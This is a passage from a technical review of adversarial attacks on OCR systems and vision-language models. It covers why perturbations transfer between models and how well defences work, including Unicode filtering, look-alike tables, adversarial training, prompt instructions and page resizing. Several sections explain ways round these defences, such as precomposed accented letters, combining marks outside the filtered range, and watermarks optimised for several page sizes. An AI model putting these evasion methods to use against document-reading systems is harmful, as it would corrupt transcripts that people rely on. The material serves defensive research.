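A perturbation is more likely to transfer between models of the same family, but it doesn't always. Transfer between related models was substantial for the ordinary ViTs, the ResNets, InternVL and LLaVA, but much weaker for the BiT models and Qwen. Between families, the results depend heavily on the attack. The success rate of attacks transferred from transformers to CNNs rose from about a quarter to 85% within a year, with the same limit on pixel changes. WASP used none of the methods behind that rise, so attacks that do use them may exceed its gains of 3 and 6 points between Qwen and InternVL.

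## Why do perturbations transfer between some models and not others?

A perturbation transfers only if the target model responds to it much as the source model does. Two models might respond alike because they learned from similar data, use the same image encoder or resize the page in the same way. They might also both simply be bad at reading accents.

### Two linear models

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total, or score, decides between two answers, such as "c" and "e". Let w₁ be the source's list of weights and w₂ the target's. The most efficient way to change the source's answer is to move the image along w₁, in whichever direction brings the score towards zero. A step of length e shifts the source's score by e × ‖w₁‖, where ‖w₁‖ is the norm, or length, of w₁. The target's score shifts by

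e × ‖w₂‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂.

Suppose both norms are 1, e is 2, and both models have a margin of 1, so a score shift of more than 1 changes either model's answer. The source's score shifts by 2, so its answer changes. The target's score shifts by 1.2 if the cosine is 0.6, which is enough to change its answer, but by only 0.2 if the cosine is 0.1, which is not.

The cosine between two unrelated models would almost never be as high as 0.6. Two random directions in an image of n pixels typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.005 for a line of text with 36,864 pixels. If a small perturbation transfers, something has probably pushed the two models' weights in similar directions.

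In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of fixed per-pixel weights, but it changes as the image changes, so the formula holds only for small steps or for functions with little curvature. An attack with many steps can follow curvature in the source model's function that the target model's function lacks. This may be why Wei and colleagues' perturbations transferred better when the attack treated attention weights as fixed, even though this made the gradient less accurate for the source model.

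The formula also assumes that the attacker can make any pixel change. An accent adds a fixed pattern of pixels, d, which shifts the two models' scores by w₁ · d and w₂ · d. The attacker searches for the mark that most harms the source model. Whether that mark transfers depends on whether marks that harm one model also tend to harm the other. The angle between the full weight vectors may not show this. A transcript also involves many decisions, so it has no single score or margin.

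### Fragile patterns in shared data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the training data. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image, scaled to average zero. A feature f is useful if it is correlated with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the correct label stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to every image. Otherwise it is fragile. The outline of a letter is probably robust, while a faint regularity in the grey pixels along its edge may be fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses both kinds of feature. Models trained on similar data should learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool all of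 these models.

To test whether fragile features are predictive, the researchers altered training images until an ordinary model gave them a wrong label. They then relabelled each image to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new model was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each class always had the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and a model trained on the original images scored 95.3%.

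The 43.7% accuracy from training on fixed wrong labels is better evidence than the 63.3% from training on random labels. Gabriel Goh showed that a model trained on the randomly labelled version could get a little of its accuracy from robust features. In the version with fixed wrong labels, robust features were associated with the wrong class, so learning them would have lowered the model's accuracy.

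Ilyas and colleagues linked fragile features to transfer. They trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Perturbations made to fool ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. The result fits the theory, but it is a correlation across only five architectures.

Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one model but did not transfer, and a new model trained on them couldn't classify images well. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single model. The result also supports the idea that the ones that transfer use features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in general, since researchers extract them from models trained on labelled images. If other kinds of training don't produce these features, they are a poor explanation for transfer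 between VLMs, whose image encoders often learn from captions.

Another theory is that perturbations work because of how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but then the features' directions can't all be at right angles. This is called superposition. If three features are evenly spaced in a plane, for example, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so strengthening one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change one feature through others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition was enough to make models vulnerable in synthetic tests where they controlled its amount. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy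 models and a ResNet18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. For a perturbation to transfer this way, both models would need similar patterns of interference, which training on similar data might produce.

### Aligned gradients and smooth source models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the linear formula to other models by replacing the weights with gradients. A small step of length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's error by about

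ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ the angle between the two models' gradients. A target with a large gradient is therefore easier to fool, whatever the source. They also argue that the source should be smooth. A complex model's error can have many small peaks that depend on the particular examples it was trained on. An attack may stop at one of these peaks, and the target may have no peak in the same place.

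They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each source. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, such as a small neural network with and without a penalty on large weights. Perturbations transferred better when the source's and target's gradients were better aligned, and simpler models were usually better sources.

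Similar data, a shared architecture or shared weights could all produce alignment, so measuring it doesn't show why two models are aligned. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why perturbations made for ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 more often than the reverse. Differences in smoothness, gradient size or margin could explain this asymmetry. So could the lower sensitivity of ViTs to fine detail that Shao and colleagues reported, since a fine-grained perturbation that fools a CNN may have little effect on a ViT.

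Work on larger models partly supports the argument about smoothness. Naseer and colleagues found that a standard attack transferred less well from DeiT-B than from DeiT-T, a transformer with about one seventeenth as many parameters. But a larger model is not necessarily less smooth, and attacks from DeiT-B transferred much better when they targeted every layer. Naseer and colleagues therefore attribute the weak transfer to the attack method rather than to the larger model's features.

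*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations transfer better when they are crafted on a model that has had adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. This complicates the theory of fragile features, because adversarial training should teach a model to ignore them. The paper suggests that adversarially trained models rely on general features that many other models also use, while ordinary models focus on small regions of the image. Its evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced the models' answers, but these don't establish why the perturbations transferred.

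### Shared adversarial directions

Even a linear model can have several unrelated directions that fool it. Each must shift the score by at least the margin m, and the largest possible number of such directions at right angles to one another is

k = (e × ‖w‖ / m)², rounded down

In the example with a norm of 1, a step of 2 and a margin of 1, k is 4. The more of these directions two models share, the more ways an attacker has to fool both.

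*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimated that the perturbations that transferred between two fully connected networks that read handwritten digits formed a 25-dimensional space. The networks' decision boundaries were also at similar distances from the original images. Because each image has 784 pixels, two randomly oriented 25-dimensional spaces would normally meet only at the original image, so the overlap isn't just a result of each network having many directions in which it can be misled.

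The shared space, like gradient alignment, doesn't show what the networks have in common. It may also be less clear in other models. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 perturbed versions of each of three small photographs and found some evidence of a low-dimensional space, but only for perturbations made on adversarially trained models.

### Shared encoders and pretraining

VLM developers can reuse an existing image encoder. If two VLMs use the same encoder weights and prepare the page identically, an altered page produces the same vectors in both. Their connectors and language models may process those vectors differently, but both VLMs start from the same damaged information.

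Shared encoder weights may explain why the WASP watermark transferred so well between two versions of LLaVA, although Han and colleagues don't report whether the two encoders have the same weights. They can't explain the transfer between the two InternVL models, whose encoders have the same architecture but different weights. The connectors in those models also have different shapes.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated several of these factors by training 60 models to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They attacked each model with AutoAttack and CW-EOT, then tested the altered images on the other 59. CW-EOT randomly rotated, shifted and resized the image while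 searching for a perturbation, so that the perturbation would survive such changes.

Pairs that share a backbone sometimes also share their pretraining or data, so simply averaging them could mislead. The researchers therefore compared pairs that differed in only one respect. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
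|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training images | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad family (CNN or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Sharing a backbone mattered much more for transfer than belonging to the same broad family. With CW-EOT, pretraining and data mattered most, possibly because an attack that has to survive rotation and resizing can't rely as much on the details of a single architecture.

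Shared weights can't explain all of the effect of pretraining. Only 120 of the 870 comparisons for this factor used the same backbone in source and target. Even if shared pretraining had raised success by 100 points in all 120, that would have added only about 14 points to the average, less than the 21.3 points for CW-EOT. Some of the effect must therefore come from models with different backbones, which can't share a full set of weights. This is good evidence that data plays a role, but it covers only one task, with one training run for each of the 60 combinations.

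### Shared preprocessing

Preprocessing can stop a perturbation from transferring, even between models with identical weights, because it changes the pixels each model receives. In the 2018 study of Tesseract, perturbations failed on OCRopus because it converted the page to black and white. Resizing can have a similar effect. Shrinking the page blends neighbouring pixels, and in Qwen2.5-VL, which combines its patches into cells of 28 by 28 pixels, it also moves the watermark's strokes relative to those cells.

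The WASP results allow a rough comparison between changing the image size and changing the model. The table gives the percentage-point rise in wrong answers compared with an ordinary watermark. Han and colleagues measured the two resizing columns on 96 pages and the last column on 200.

| Made for | Same model, original size | Same model, resized page | Smaller model in the family, original size |
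|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | +93.4 | +7.5 to +17.7 | +11.0 |
| InternVL-8B | +62.6 | +38.1 to +56.9 | +38.0 |

For Qwen, resizing the page weakened the attack about as much as switching to the smaller model. This suggests that the attack transfers poorly to Qwen-3B at least partly because the perturbation is fragile. InternVL's perturbations survived both changes better.

A version of the Qwen watermark optimised for several image sizes already exists, so this explanation would be easy to test by trying that version on Qwen-3B. If it transfers much better than the original, the two models have more in common than the 11-point gain suggests.

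### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the models arrange those representations similarly. They prove this for a simple case with two networks that give the same score for every input. One calculates an internal vector φ(x) and then the score w · φ(x). The other rotates every internal vector and adjusts its final weights to compensate.

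Any change to the input x has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds the same change δ directly to both internal vectors, the scores shift by

w · δ in the source and w · (Qδ) in the target

where Q is the matrix that undoes the target's rotation. When δ points along w, the harm to the target divided by the harm to the source is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, its average size is about √(2/πH). With 768 dimensions, the target's score shifts by only about 3% as much as the source's, and half the time it shifts in the direction that helps the target.

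The researchers also trained ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations of the input image transferred between them with little or no loss. Perturbations of the internal vectors mostly failed to transfer, except occasionally at layer 1, where the networks may not have diverged much. The smallest limit tested on the size of changes was 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

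Adding accents to a string changes the model's input, so the attack can transfer under the theory, but the proof guarantees transfer only between models that already give the same outputs. WASP is harder to classify because it changes pixels but chooses those changes by their effect on the source model's internal vectors.

Gupta and colleagues argue that in a VLM with a separate image encoder, an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal vectors than like an input. They compared several such VLMs just after the connector and found that no two had similar vectors for the same pictures. This could explain the weak transfer between Qwen and InternVL. However, if an image can count as either an input or a change to internal representations, the theory can explain successful and failed transfer equally well, unless someone measures how similar the models are before the attack.

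### Accents as unfamiliar text

With text, transfer may have a simpler explanation than shared fragile features. If most accents are rare in the training data, several models may fail on them just because they were trained on few examples.

A linear model shows how two models could respond differently to the same mark. If a pixel is blank, with a value of zero, in every training image, its weight has no effect on the score, so reducing the training error doesn't change that weight. The weight stays close to its random starting value unless a general penalty on weight size shrinks it. Two models that start from different random values will then respond to a mark on that pixel in unrelated ways, and both may be wrong. Real networks reuse weights across the image, so a new accent is never completely unfamiliar, but their response to it may still depend partly on their random starting weights.

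Perturbations can appear to transfer just because the marks are rare. Suppose five random marks make the target model misread 60% of sentences. Marks found by a search on another model may then also succeed about 60% of the time, even if the search did nothing to make them more effective against the target. A better measure of transfer is how much more often these marks succeed than random marks on the same sentences.

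Two models that make identical mistakes don't necessarily share a fragile feature. GlotOCR Bench found that VLMs often replace unfamiliar characters with similar, familiar ones, so two models could independently replace the same unfamiliar letter with the same familiar one.

The rarity explanation can be tested, because it implies that training a model on the rare marks should help. Training did help GLM-OCR with Lakota, but those marks were part of the normal spelling and hadn't been selected by a search for ones that cause errors.

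### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a researcher finds five harmful marks for one model, saves the string and tries it on another. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result on the new model |
|---|---|
| Shared fragile features | Searched marks do more harm than random ones, mainly to models trained on similar data |
| Aligned gradients and a smooth source | Searched marks do more harm when both models respond similarly to the same marks, and marks from a smoother source transfer better |
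| Shared adversarial directions | Many different sets of marks found for the source also harm the target |
| Shared encoder | Searched marks do much more harm than random ones if the encoder is the same, even with a different decoder |
| Shared preprocessing | The advantage over random marks shrinks when the new model resizes or crops the line differently |
| Attack on inputs | Marks transfer if the models respond alike to the altered text, even if their internal vectors differ |
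| Rare accents | Searched marks do little more harm than random ones, and training on accented text reduces the harm from both |

These predictions assume that both models receive the same rendered image. If the text is rendered in another font, a mark that relied on particular pixels may no longer mislead a model, but an accent that misleads it by being unfamiliar should still cause errors.

### How the explanations fit the known pattern

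Perturbations often transferred among ordinary ViTs and among ResNets, which fits nearly all of these explanations because models in each group have similar architectures and training data. BiT models are more useful for comparing the explanations because perturbations seldom transferred between them, even though they also have similar architectures and shared a large image collection in training. Similar data and architecture are therefore evidently not enough for perturbations to transfer.

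BiT models may be poor sources of transferable perturbations. Perturbations made for BiT-50 seldom fooled other models, while those made for ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50 more than half the time. This fits the argument that the source model's smoothness affects transfer, though transfer rates alone don't show how smooth BiT-50 is.

Weak transfer between model families is also poor evidence that the models share no weaknesses, since better attack methods greatly increased transfer from transformers to CNNs on the same models.

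Mamede and colleagues also found that results from a single source model can be misleading. Perturbations from an average source succeeded 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. But for 64.5% of images, at least one perturbation worked from a source that had a different backbone and lacked the target's full training data. That figure is high partly because each image gets 60 to 80 tries. If every try had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 60 would succeed about 70% of the time. An attacker would also need feedback from the target to know which perturbation had worked.

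### An experiment to separate the causes

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer results suggest that architecture matters but don't isolate the cause. Researchers could try to isolate it by adapting the deepfake study's design to small OCR models. They would add the same type of decoder to four pretrained image encoders (two separately trained copies of a ViT and two of a CNN). Half of the OCR models would squeeze each line of text into a square, and half would keep its proportions and add blank space. Half would train on plain English, and half on English with some of the marks from the diacritic search added at random.

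These choices give 16 combinations. Training each one three times would produce 48 models, or 2,256 ordered pairs of source and target, and would show how much transfer varies by chance. For each model, the researchers would search for five harmful marks in each of 200 sentences. At 352 transcriptions per sentence, the search would take about 3.4 million transcriptions across all 48 models, or 39 days on one processor at one transcription per second. Testing the saved images on every other model would add 451,200 transcriptions.

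Each target would also read the unmarked sentences and copies with five random marks. The main measure would be how many more errors the searched marks cause than the random ones. Comparing pairs of models that differ only in architecture, pretrained encoder or preprocessing would then show how much of that difference depends on each. A few extra models with encoders frozen during training would show the effect of identical encoder weights.

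The researchers would test the rarity explanation by training models on 36 of the 73 marks and keeping the other 37 for testing. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, training should reduce errors mostly on the 36 marks used in training, for both random and searched placements. If searched placements of those marks still transfer much better than random ones, the models must share some other weakness. The researchers could also make watermarks for the same 48 models to find out whether pixel changes transfer for the same reasons.

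## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The simplest defence against added diacritics is to delete them. Boucher and colleagues recommend removing every match of the pattern [\u0300-\u036f], which covers Unicode's main block of combining marks, from a string before a program renders it. They write that this fully mitigates the attack. They didn't test this experimentally, but it follows for their own English examples because all 73 marks in their search fall inside that range. Deleting them restores the original string, which produces the same image as before when rendered in the same font.

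An attacker who knows about the filter has several ways around it, however.

### What the filter misses

A filter that deletes combining marks within a set range of code points can miss some altered letters. If the ȯ in "prȯblem" is stored as an o followed by a combining dot (U+0307), the filter deletes the dot. But Unicode also has a single code point for ȯ, U+022F, which looks the same on the page and is outside the range. An attacker can type that character directly. It can also appear by accident, because some programs convert text to Unicode Normalization Form C before the filter runs, which merges the o and the dot into one character.

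The remedy is to split such characters with Form D before deleting the marks. Form KD also converts formatted characters, such as superscripts, to plain ones. The table shows what is left of six characters after each treatment.

| Character in the string | Filter alone | Form D, then filter | Form KD, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| e followed by U+0301 | e | e | e |
| é (U+00E9) | é | e | e |
| Superscript ˢ (U+02E2) | ˢ | ˢ | s |
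| ø (U+00F8) | ø | ø | ø |
| e followed by U+1DC4, a macron joined to an acute | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cyrillic о (U+043E) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Stripping diacritics leaves ø, ł and đ unchanged because Unicode treats the stroke as part of each letter, not as a separate mark. A developer who wants plain letters has to list replacements for them by hand.

U+1DC4 survives the filter because it belongs to one of four further blocks of combining marks, which start at U+1AB0, U+1DC0, U+20D0 and U+FE20. The filter's range holds 112 code points, so it misses 144 of the 256 marks Boucher and colleagues counted. They limited their search to marks the Arial Unicode font supports, but an attacker could use the others in any font that draws them. Adding the four blocks to the pattern closes this gap. Deleting everything Unicode classes as a mark would go too far, because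 it would remove most of the vowel signs in Hindi.

### Look-alikes

Normalisation doesn't merge look-alikes, so the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of confusable characters, which maps each one to a standard representative. A program uses the table to calculate a string's "skeleton":

1. Convert the string to Form D.
2. Remove characters that normally draw nothing, such as zero-width spaces.
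3. Replace each remaining character with its representative.
4. Convert the result to Form D again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. "Paypal" written with Cyrillic letters has the same skeleton as the ordinary spelling, so a website can refuse to register the Cyrillic version as a new name.

The skeleton is meant for comparison and makes poor replacement text. It turns the digit 1 into the letter l, so a bill for £1 would become one for £l. The blogger paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table has about 6,565 entries and treats 31 characters differently from Form KC. One is the long s (ſ) of old books, which Form KC turns into s and the table turns into f. In running text, it would be safer to replace a word only if it isn't in a dictionary and its skeleton matches a dictionary word's.

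The table doesn't remove accents either. It merges marks that look alike, such as certain Hebrew points and the dot above, but a dotted letter still has a different skeleton from the plain letter.

Two other checks from the Unicode Consortium are of limited help. One flags strings that mix scripts, so it would catch a Cyrillic о in "problem" but not "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. It would also miss added accents, because an accented Latin letter normally still counts as Latin. The other check applies to the display names in email addresses and allows at most four marks in a row, and never the same mark twice in a row, so five letters with a different mark on each would pass.

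Eger and colleagues tried a blunter method that covers accents and look-alikes together. It replaced every character outside the English alphabet and punctuation with the English character whose image was most similar. On text with one accent per letter, this brought the language models almost back to their scores on unaltered text, whatever share of the letters had accents. The method slightly lowered scores on unaltered text, which contains some genuine foreign words. It did less well on the broader list of replacements, partly because a small raised s didn't score as similar to an ordinary s in the image comparison.

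### What deletion does to other languages

In English, deleting accents affects little beyond the spelling of "café" and some people's names. In many other languages, it turns some words into different ones. Russian й is a separate letter, but Unicode's Form D splits it into и and a combining breve. Deleting the breve turns мой, the singular "my", into мои, the plural. In Yorùbá, deleting the accents turns *ìgbà* ("season") into *igba* ("two hundred").

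The narrow filter deletes only marks stored as separate code points, so it does less of this damage but misses some attacks. It leaves most German text alone because ü is usually stored as one code point. Converting the text to Form D first lets the filter catch more attacks, but the filter then also deletes every genuine umlaut. Even without that conversion, the narrow filter would damage Yorùbá. Unicode has no single code point for ẹ́, which carries both a dot and a tone mark, so the filter would delete the tone mark from that letter while leaving it on á.

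A developer who knows the language could keep only its own accented letters and delete all other marks. Someone attacking German text could then add umlauts only to a, o and u. If a 40-character sentence has eight of those letters without umlauts, the attacker has eight ways to add one mark, instead of 2,920. But some of those eight changes produce another real word, as when *schon* becomes *schön*. The rule would also strip the accents from Czech and Vietnamese names in German text.

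All these methods need the encoded text. They can protect a web form or an email, but a scan, a photograph or a printed page has no code points to delete. That includes the printed legal disclosures that Boucher and colleagues imagine. Deleting accents from the OCR output repairs only the letters whose marks the system copied, and most of TrOCR's errors were of other kinds.

### Training the reader

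Where deleting marks would do too much harm, Boucher and colleagues recommend adversarial training on altered text. They didn't test it. In its full form, the training looks for the model weights θ that minimise

average over lines of max L(f_θ(render(x + Δ)), y), where Δ is at most β added marks

Here x is a line of text, y is the transcript the model should produce, and L measures the model's error. Because of the maximum, every line needs its own search for the most harmful marks. With the search from *When Vision Fails*, 100,000 training lines would take 35.2 million transcriptions, or 407 days on one processor at one transcription per second. The model's weights also change during training, so marks found early may no longer be the most harmful later.

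Training with randomly added marks takes much less work, and Eger and colleagues' results for language models suggest that it can help. They replaced a fifth of the characters in the training text with similar-looking ones, and higher rates didn't seem to work any better. On test text with half its characters replaced, this training raised the score for grouping words into phrases by 17 percentage points, measured as a percentage of the score on clean text. Training on random replacements that didn't resemble the originals also helped, but less.

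Training helped the pronunciation model when the test used the same accents as the training text, but not when the test used replacements missing from that text. This problem is manageable for combining marks, because there are only a few hundred and the training text can include them all.

These models processed encoded text rather than images. For models that read images, the best evidence comes from GLM-OCR, where ordinary training removed most of the errors on Lakota, though an attack might still succeed after such training. Training on varied fonts should also help, since a model trained on one font may learn only that font's version of an accent, but neither result tests this.

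### When ignoring a change is the error

Boucher and colleagues warn that adversarial training brings a new risk. A model that has learned to ignore small changes may also ignore those that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered image x′ that meets three conditions:

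- the model gives the same answer for x′ as for the original x
- people give a different answer for x′, and it is a valid one
- the change is no larger than a limit ε

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a model trained to resist changes of that size still outputs 3. A program made such images automatically by finding the most similar image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copying over part of the difference. One of the researchers also made some by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

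The table shows how often models agreed with people on the images where people saw a new digit. It compares an ordinary model with five that researchers built to resist small changes.

| Limit on the change | Ordinary model | Five resistant models |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 of the brightness range | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 of the brightness range | 51% | 8–27% |

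Every resistant model did worse than the ordinary one, although some faced larger changes than they were built to resist, or changes of a different kind. The clearest case is a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The guarantee was valid, but it was defined by the original label, which was no longer correct once the digit had changed. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

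These results are for digits, but the argument also applies to text. A 6-by-4-pixel accent changes 24 pixels, about as many as it took to turn the 3 into a 5. If training teaches a model to give the same transcript whether or not a vowel has two dots, it will give the same output for *schon* and *schön*, and at least one will be wrong. But in English, a ring below a t never makes a different word, so a model can safely ignore it.

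Boucher and colleagues describe the risk slightly differently, as a model learning to recognise characters that people can no longer read. Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes such images because it requires people to see a valid but different digit. Errors of this second kind are more worrying for OCR because the page is legible and the transcript looks plausible.

The effect of training on altered text depends on which transcript is treated as correct. If the target for "prȯblem" is "problem", the model learns to drop marks. If the target is "prȯblem", it learns to copy them, and a filter can then delete them where the language allows. This second approach preserves the difference between *schon* and *schön* and makes the filter usable on scans, but the model must copy unusual marks accurately. The Lakota result suggests this is possible for marks in regular use.

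### Telling a model not to correct

A user of a commercial VLM can't retrain it but can change the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested a prompt that warned of typos, scrambled words and random characters, and told the model to copy everything exactly. They used English pages and two open models of 4 billion parameters, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the total word error rate, which is the clean rate plus the reported increase on altered pages.

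| Model and prompt | Clean | Shuffled | Similar letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, standard prompt | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| With the instruction | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| With the instruction and reasoning | 0.29% | 1.50% | 1.81% | 1.55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard prompt | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| With the instruction | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |
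| With the instruction and reasoning | 0.44% | 1.51% | 1.42% | 0.85% |

Lee and colleagues report that the instruction cut the damage by roughly 30 to 50%. They measured damage as the increase in error rate over the same prompt's score on clean pages, and the clean scores were worse with the instruction. The total error rate on altered pages fell by only 10 to 26%. On a shuffled page of 599 words, Qwen3-VL-4B would get about 10 words wrong instead of 14.

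It is also unclear how much the instruction increases errors on clean pages. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-4B's clean error rate returned to 0.29%, but the model produced no reasoning, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps chance or a change in how the software formatted the prompt. With the standard prompt, the same model lost 3.31 points on shuffled pages in the main benchmark and 2.04 in this test, a larger difference than the instruction made. Still, the instruction reduced the total error on altered pages in all six comparisons, so it probably helps a little.

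The reasoning test doesn't show whether reasoning would help, because Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks. A fair test would need a model that works through the letters, though Lee and colleagues take this result as confirmation that reading doesn't benefit from deliberation. They also report only overall errors for these prompts, so it is unclear whether the instruction reduced rewriting or another kind of error.

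### Resizing the page

The defences described so far deal with altered characters. To defend against altered pixels, a developer can resize the image before the model reads it. Han and colleagues tested how much this helps against WASP. The table shows how often each watermark turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Longest side | Ordinary watermark | WASP | WASP made for several sizes |
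|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 4.2% | 97.6% | 86.0% |
| | At most 1,280 pixels | 9.1% | 16.6% | 32.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | Original | 9.4% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| | At most 1,280 pixels | 10.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

Resizing the page protected Qwen2.5-VL much better than InternVL2.5 against the standard attack. The attack designed for several page sizes still scored 24 points above an ordinary watermark on Qwen2.5-VL, and shrinking the page lowered its score on InternVL2.5 by only about 5 points.

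With an ordinary watermark, resizing only slightly lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-VL's answers and the correct ones, from 0.86 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the standard WASP watermark, resizing raised it from 0.02 to 0.79. The defence is therefore worth having for that model, but a smaller image isn't always safer. The attack made for several sizes succeeded less often at a limit of 1,600 pixels (22.8%) than at 1,280.

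Resizing does not stop attacks that add accents, because it shrinks a dark accent together with its letter. An attacker who searches for marks by testing them on the whole system, including the resizing step, will find some that survive. TrOCR already resizes every line, and the diacritic attack still worked on it.

### Comparing two unlike readers

If two systems rarely make the same mistake, a developer can run both and send the inputs they disagree on to a person. *When Vision Fails*, FaithC4 and the WASP study don't test this defence, but some of their results suggest what to expect from it.

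On the shuffled English pages of FaithC4, docTR never changed a shuffled word back to the original, so comparing its output with olmOCR-2's would expose nearly all of olmOCR-2's silent corrections. A person would have to check each disagreement. Adding the two systems' error rates gives an upper limit of about 6 wrongly read words on a clean page of 599 words and about 27 on a shuffled page, not counting words that a system inserts. A jump from 6 disagreements to 27 would be a useful sign that something is wrong with the page.

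An error goes undetected only if both systems make the same one. If docTR and olmOCR-2 made errors independently on shuffled pages, both would misread the same word about once in six pages, and they would often misread it differently. Real systems tend to struggle with the same faint or unusual words, so this estimate is a best case.

The two readers should come from different model families, because WASP watermarks transferred much better between the two InternVL models than between Qwen and InternVL. But an attacker who knows about both readers can optimise against them together, as Mahmood and colleagues did with photographs. All of these results concern altered pixels, so they don't show how well two readers would protect against diacritics.

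The choice of system matters too. Lee and colleagues found that systems which lost more accuracy on pages of random letters also tended to be worse at extracting product codes from real documents (a rank correlation of −0.76 across 12 systems). A short test with random strings is therefore a quick way to screen candidates. MinerU2.5-Pro did well on both tasks, with an F1 of 99.1 on the codes when a language model extracted them from its transcripts. But WASP made its close relative MinerU2.5 miss most of the text on a page, so a system that handles altered letters well may still be vulnerable to altered pixels.

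### Matching the defence to the input

| Input | Suitable defence | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text in English | Convert to Form KD, delete marks from all five blocks, replace letters such as ø and look-alikes from a list, then render | Loses accents in names and loanwords |
| Encoded text in a language with diacritics | Keep the language's own accented letters and delete other marks | Attackers can still add accents that the language uses |
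| Scans, photographs and print | Use a reader trained to copy marks, compare it with an unlike reader, and clean the transcript only if the language allows | Needs training data and a person to check disagreements |
| Images whose pixels someone may have altered | Resize the page and compare two unlike readers | An attacker can prepare for several sizes or for both readers |
| Documents that need a literal transcript, typos included | Choose a reader that seldom rewrites, tell a VLM not to correct, and don't delete marks | The instruction removes only some of the errors |
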